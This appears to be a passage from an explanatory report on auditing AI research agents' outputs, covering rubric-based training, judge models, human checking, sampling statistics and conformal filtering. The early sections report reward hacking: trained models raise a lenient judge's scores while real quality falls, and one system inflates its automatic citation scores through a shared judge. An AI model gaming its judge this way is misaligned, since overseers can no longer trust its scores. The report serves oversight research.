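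The criteria changed as training went on. At each step, a model read the agent's latest answers and wrote new criteria. Some rewarded useful facts the agent had just found, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to raise citation precision. The program kept the criteria on which the answers differed most. Updating the criteria raised scores by up to 2 points on average compared with a fixed list, and the advantage grew with longer training. Most of the gain therefore came from training on criteria, whether or not they were updated.

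Other experiments found that the reward can keep rising after quality starts to fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% and then declined. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Stricter marking could explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

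Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying any one of them. For the largest model on science questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, which slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without the remedy, the score had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more, but the training judge's score doesn't show when the peak occurs.

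*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked the training judge's marks against those of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, it measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, inferred things that the answer never stated, or accepted an answer that mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. A judge model could make any of these mistakes when marking nuggets.

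Better judging did not solve the problem, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. In the medical run with the more accurate judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

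The comparison without the rubric has its own bias, because the instructions told the judges to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which favoured the original model. It also used no human judges. The direction of the result is still plausible, since answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers contained more false claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues found almost no link between how many "contains something" criteria an answer met and the share of its claims that were false. Factual precision could therefore stay the same while readers met more errors.

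### Evidence for the safeguards

*Insider Knowledge* recommends keeping keys secret and running evaluations on platforms where developers can't see them. Revealing human-written keys led to near-perfect scores, which is good evidence for secrecy and shows that having people write the key isn't enough. People's choices still seem harder to guess than a model's, as the inflated scores from the Llama-written key in *DoGMaTiQ* suggest. None of these studies ran the same evaluation both openly and blind to measure how much protection blinding gives.

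The two training studies can't separate the benefit of using a judge from a different model family from that of using a better judge. In both, outside judges detected a decline that the training judge missed, and in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, scores on a separate benchmark with criteria written by doctors peaked at about the same time as the panel's. But the outside judges were also much stronger models. One of the three on the panel, GPT-5.4, came from the same company as GPT-4o-mini, and it also marked the trained model down. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy on the best answers matters most, and those are also the answers where Clarke and Dietz found the least agreement with people.

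New topics prevent a system from using an answer key it has already seen, but they don't prevent it from raising its scores when it shares a judge with the evaluation. The TREC 2025 requests were new, yet Crucible's filter still raised its automatic citation scores to 0.99.

An easy way to test the judge is to delete the part of an answer that should earn a mark and have the judge score the answer again. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that the judge sometimes still gives the mark, which shows that it wasn't relying on the deleted evidence.

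Regular human marking has the most direct support. In TREC 2024, assessors judged only 27 of the 301 queries, which was enough to expose the run that fell from 5th place to 28th but too few to separate systems with similar scores. Dietz and Yang, whose own judge is fully automatic, say that reliable evaluation must involve human assessors. No one has measured how often people should mark, or how much. The marking also has to be independent of the model. Dietz warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that some common ways of involving experts anchor them to the model's output until they only rubber-stamp it. NIST's assessors agreed with GPT-4o's citation labels more often when they saw those labels before judging, so anyone marking a sample to catch a model's mistakes shouldn't see its labels beforehand.

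## Auditing one long report with limited expert time

Human marking has the best support as a safeguard, but someone with a single long report can rarely pay people to mark all of it. Research on scalable oversight offers a general answer, which is to divide the work into parts small enough to evaluate, judge the parts, and combine the judgments. For an agent's report, this works only if three things are true:

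- The report divides into parts that a checker can judge separately.
- A person or model that could not have written the report can still judge each part.
- The judgments on the parts add up to a sound verdict on the whole.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

### Dividing the work

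Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can do difficult thinking by splitting it into small tasks, with each worker seeing only one task. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was an early large test of this idea at OpenAI. A program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. During training, people judged each summary against the text it was made from, without reading the book. People needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one small task took.

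Some errors came from dividing the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about missing themes built from many small details, such as growing resentment, because no single detail is important enough for a chapter summary. Similarly, if every section of a research report rounds a result slightly in a drug's favour, no single claim may look wrong enough to flag.

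Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5 mini split questions into about nine subtasks each and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. On the questions where the model had been least confident, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for factual searches and 25 for long passages, but fell by 42 for graduate-level science. Accuracy didn't change on three sets of questions about deception. For these, the model had split up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, but never created a subtask to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These results are rough, because they cover fewer than 200 questions from eight sources.

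A list of a report's claims can have the same gap, because it contains only what the report states. It may leave out questions such as whether there is enough evidence to recommend the drug, so the auditor has to add them by hand.

### Judging the parts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had online workers check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the majority verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

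Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the workers also saw the AI's search results and quotations from sources. When they saw its reasoning and verdict as well, they did worse than unaided workers on the sentences the AI had got wrong. After the pool of workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy was 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with 416 people on eight sets of safety-related questions. On questions the model had got wrong, the majority answer of three unaided people was right about 37% of the time. This fell to 21% when people saw three candidate answers from a model, and to 22% when they worked through a list of subtasks. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with assistance did better on the questions the model had got right. The subtask lists often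 left people little to do; on one set of questions, the model had already filled in every subtask in 87% of sessions. The comparison was observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop. Still, an expert who receives 240 claims with a verdict beside each one is in much the same position as the people who had assistance in this study.

Checking also tends to increase people's confidence in a text. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people became more confident in long answers from an early version of GPT-4 after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from the model on how to check its claims gave no overall advantage. The layout of the evidence also affects how well people check it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found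 that people missed small but important errors when a display listed every step an agent had taken. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

The most encouraging result comes from peer review, where Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, gave reviewers a report on each paper that listed its claims, a status for each one, and the passage, publication or program output behind that status. Over 36 papers, reviewers with these reports found an average of 9.4 problems in 24.8 minutes, compared with 5.6 problems in 95.6 minutes without them. The model calls cost about $3.20 per paper. These counts don't show how many problems the reviewers overlooked because the report had missed them. In a separate test on 300 papers, the system labelled 6.8% of the faulty claims as supported.

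Together, these studies suggest that a weaker overseer can judge many claims but is least reliable where the AI checker is also wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that human review is another stage of checking, whose reliability someone has to establish. An auditor can do that by mixing a few deliberately altered claims into the ones the expert reviews, as Huang and colleagues did.

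### Adding up the judgments

In the book experiment, people rated the summaries of whole books significantly lower than the summaries at any individual step. Errors from each level carried over into the next. A person comparing a summary with the summaries below it could also approve one that faithfully repeated their errors. Labellers reported that one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

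The difficulty of combining judgments doesn't depend on the model, so it remains even though today's models are much stronger than those were and could read a whole book at once. One false claim or missing caveat can overturn a recommendation, so an audit has to treat some claims as more important than others.

### An audit of a 240-claim report

Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether to stock veloprine, the imaginary blood-pressure drug. The agent recommends it in a report that splits into 240 separate claims. The hospital has one specialist, who could audit the report like this:

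1. Before opening the report, the specialist lists ten vital facts and five caveats that it should contain. Reading the report first could make its own selection of facts seem complete.
2. The specialist works backwards from the recommendation, asking of each claim whether the recommendation would still stand if that claim were false. Twelve claims turn out to be essential.
3. A judge model compares all 240 claims with their sources. It passes 216, including the twelve essential ones, and flags 24.
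4. The specialist checks the twelve essential claims, the 24 flagged ones, and a random 60 of the other 204, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Huang and colleagues limited expert time in a similar way. They used a sampling procedure to select 40 claims per report for specialists to check, based on each claim's importance and risk of error.

In this example, the list made in advance shows that the report never mentions the eleven liver injuries. While checking the essential claims, the specialist looks beyond the cited article and finds that the nine-point advantage over a placebo, which the judge had passed, was later corrected to six. The recommendation now needs another look, even if the other 228 claims are correct.

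### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge passed 90% of the claims, but that isn't the share that are true. The auditor also needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true claims it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of false claims it flags. The estimate is:

true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, this gives (0.90 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or about 92%. In whole claims, the expected result is roughly:

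| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 210 | 11 | 221 |
| False | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Total | 216 | 24 | 240 |

Checking the flags would therefore uncover about 13 false claims and leave about six among those the judge passed.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the judge's sensitivity were 98%, the same number of passes would imply that only 88% of the claims were true. If it were 90%, they would imply that all of them were. The specialist could measure specificity by giving the judge 20 claims known to be false, but if the judge caught 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 88%. The specialist would also need to measure the rates on similar claims, since a judge's leniency changes with the model and the task.

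What the judge is told about the writer can also matter. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When its instructions understated the writer's error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the correct rate. A judge's instructions shouldn't describe the writer as reliable unless someone has measured that.

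### What a random sample can show

If the specialist finds no errors in the 60 sampled claims, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is still about 5%. This is because if 5% of the claims in a large pool were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. Lijo approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of clean checks. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 clean checks, which is more than the number of claims in the report.

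The exact limit here is slightly lower, at eight wrong claims (3.9%), because the sample includes more than a quarter of the 204 claims. If six of the 204 were wrong, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about one time in eight.

If the specialist finds two errors instead, the best estimate is 2/60 × 204, or about seven wrong claims in the group. This estimate doesn't depend on the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because it comes directly from claims the judge passed. But the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 20.

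### The twelve essential claims

According to the table, a claim that passes the judge is true about 97% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all twelve essential claims are true is 0.97¹², or 69%. To raise that chance to 95%, each claim would need a 99.6% chance of being true.

Errors in a report often aren't independent, because several claims may come from the same source. The chance that all twelve claims are true could be from 64% to 97%, depending on how much the errors overlap. Grouping the claims by source helps because a specialist who finds one wrong source can then find several wrong claims.

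Direct checking makes a large difference even if the specialist misses some errors. Suppose the specialist corrects four in five of the errors the judge missed and introduces no new ones. Each essential claim is then 99.4% likely to be true, and the chance that all twelve are true rises to 93%.

### How long it takes

Measured checking times vary with the difficulty of the claims and with what counts as a check. The online workers in Jain and colleagues' study took 2.4 minutes to judge a sentence at first, and about 4.2 minutes to judge a harder one. The doctors who used Cochrane reviews took about six minutes per fact. Huang and colleagues' specialists took about 25 minutes per claim, though a single claim can take hours.

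The table applies these figures to the veloprine audit. The time for writing the list is how long NIST's assessors took to write one from scratch. The two minutes for finding each item in the report is an assumption.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the list of facts and caveats | 1 | 150 | 2.5 |
| Look for each listed item in the report | 15 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Check the essential claims | 12 | 25 | 5.0 |
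| Check the flagged claims | 24 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Check the random sample | 60 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Total | | | 14.6 |

Checking all 240 claims would take 24 hours at six minutes each or 100 hours at 25 minutes each. For comparison, in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 climate scientists spent a total of 46.5 hours writing and checking an 8,000-word report on 79 papers with an AI assistant.

If fourteen hours is still too much, an assistant could check the random sample, since most of those claims only need to be compared with a source. This would cut the specialist's share to 10.4 hours. A specialist with only one working day could cover the list and the essential claims, which together take eight hours. The hospital would then know little about the other claims, but it would have checked the ones that could overturn the recommendation.

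Lijo's model of checking gives a reason for this order. In the model, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above κ/(c − R). κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, c is the time eventually lost to an undetected error, and R is the time needed to fix an error that the checker finds. Among the claims the judge passed, the chance of an error is 6/216, or 2.8%. If κ is five minutes and R is ten, checking one of these claims is worthwhile only if an undetected error would waste more than 190 minutes. An error that led someone to buy the wrong drug would waste more than that, but a wrong detail of veloprine's chemistry probably wouldn't.

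### Deleting doubtful claims with conformal filtering

Instead of giving the specialist a list of doubtful claims, software could delete them. Conformal filtering chooses how strictly to delete so that, in a stated share of cases, nothing unsupported remains. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced the method for text from language models. In the version that Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, describe, it has four steps:

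1. Someone labels every claim in a set of past answers as supported or unsupported. A scoring program gives each claim a number, such as its similarity to the retrieved passages.
2. For each past answer, the program records the highest score of any unsupported claim. Deleting everything up to that score would have removed all the answer's unsupported claims.
3. The program puts the n recorded scores in ascending order. For a target of 1 − α, it takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
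4. In a new answer, the program keeps only the claims that score above the threshold.

With nine past answers and a target of 80%, the threshold is the eighth-lowest recorded score, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the scores are 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.83, the threshold is 0.70. The highest-scoring unsupported claim in a new answer of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions below, between or above these scores. Eight of those positions are below 0.70, so there is an 80% chance that the filter removes that claim and every other unsupported claim.

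*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) describes a guarantee that the probability of a filtered answer containing any false claim is at most α. The guarantee applies across many similar requests, and setting α to 0.05 doesn't mean that 95% of the claims in a particular report are true. It also doesn't cover omissions, which the filter can cause, because a caveat that appears in few sources may get a low score and be removed.

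An answer with no claims left also counts as a success. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), GPT-4o mini met a 95% target on one set of questions with a success rate of 96.4%, but more than 90% of its answers were empty, and only 72% of the rest were fully supported. Rehman and Yeh's later experiments with search agents, which used GPT-6 Luna and a small Llama model, had better results. At the 95% target, the filter kept 11% to 43% of the claims, depending on the model and the questions. It left at least one claim in 17% to 60% of the answers, and 89% to 96% of those answers were fully supported. Each setting used only 60 questions.

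The guarantee also depends on the labels being accurate. In both of these studies, the same model wrote the answers and labelled the claims. If a model labels an outdated claim such as veloprine's nine points "supported", the claim counts as correct under the guarantee.

The past answers must also resemble the new one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied those thresholds to another model's answers. The share of answers without errors could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Adding plausible false claims to the new answers had the same effect. Also adding enough of them to the past answers brought the share back to the target, but left more answers empty. A hospital that changed its research agent would therefore need to label new reports and set a new threshold.

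The method requires a lot of labelling when reports are long. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled reports, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. At 240 claims each, that is 4,560 labels, or about 320 hours of work at the online workers' rate for harder sentences. A report with 19 false claims also gives the filter 19 chances to miss one, which raises the threshold and removes more true claims.

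Deleting claims one at a time can also damage an argument by removing a premise and leaving the conclusion. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning in which claims depend on one another. For a single report, it may be more useful to keep every claim and use the scores to decide which ones the specialist should check first. Scoring can take little computation. In the 2026 robustness tests, small models that test whether a text supports a claim did as well as much larger ones while using less than a hundredth of the computation.
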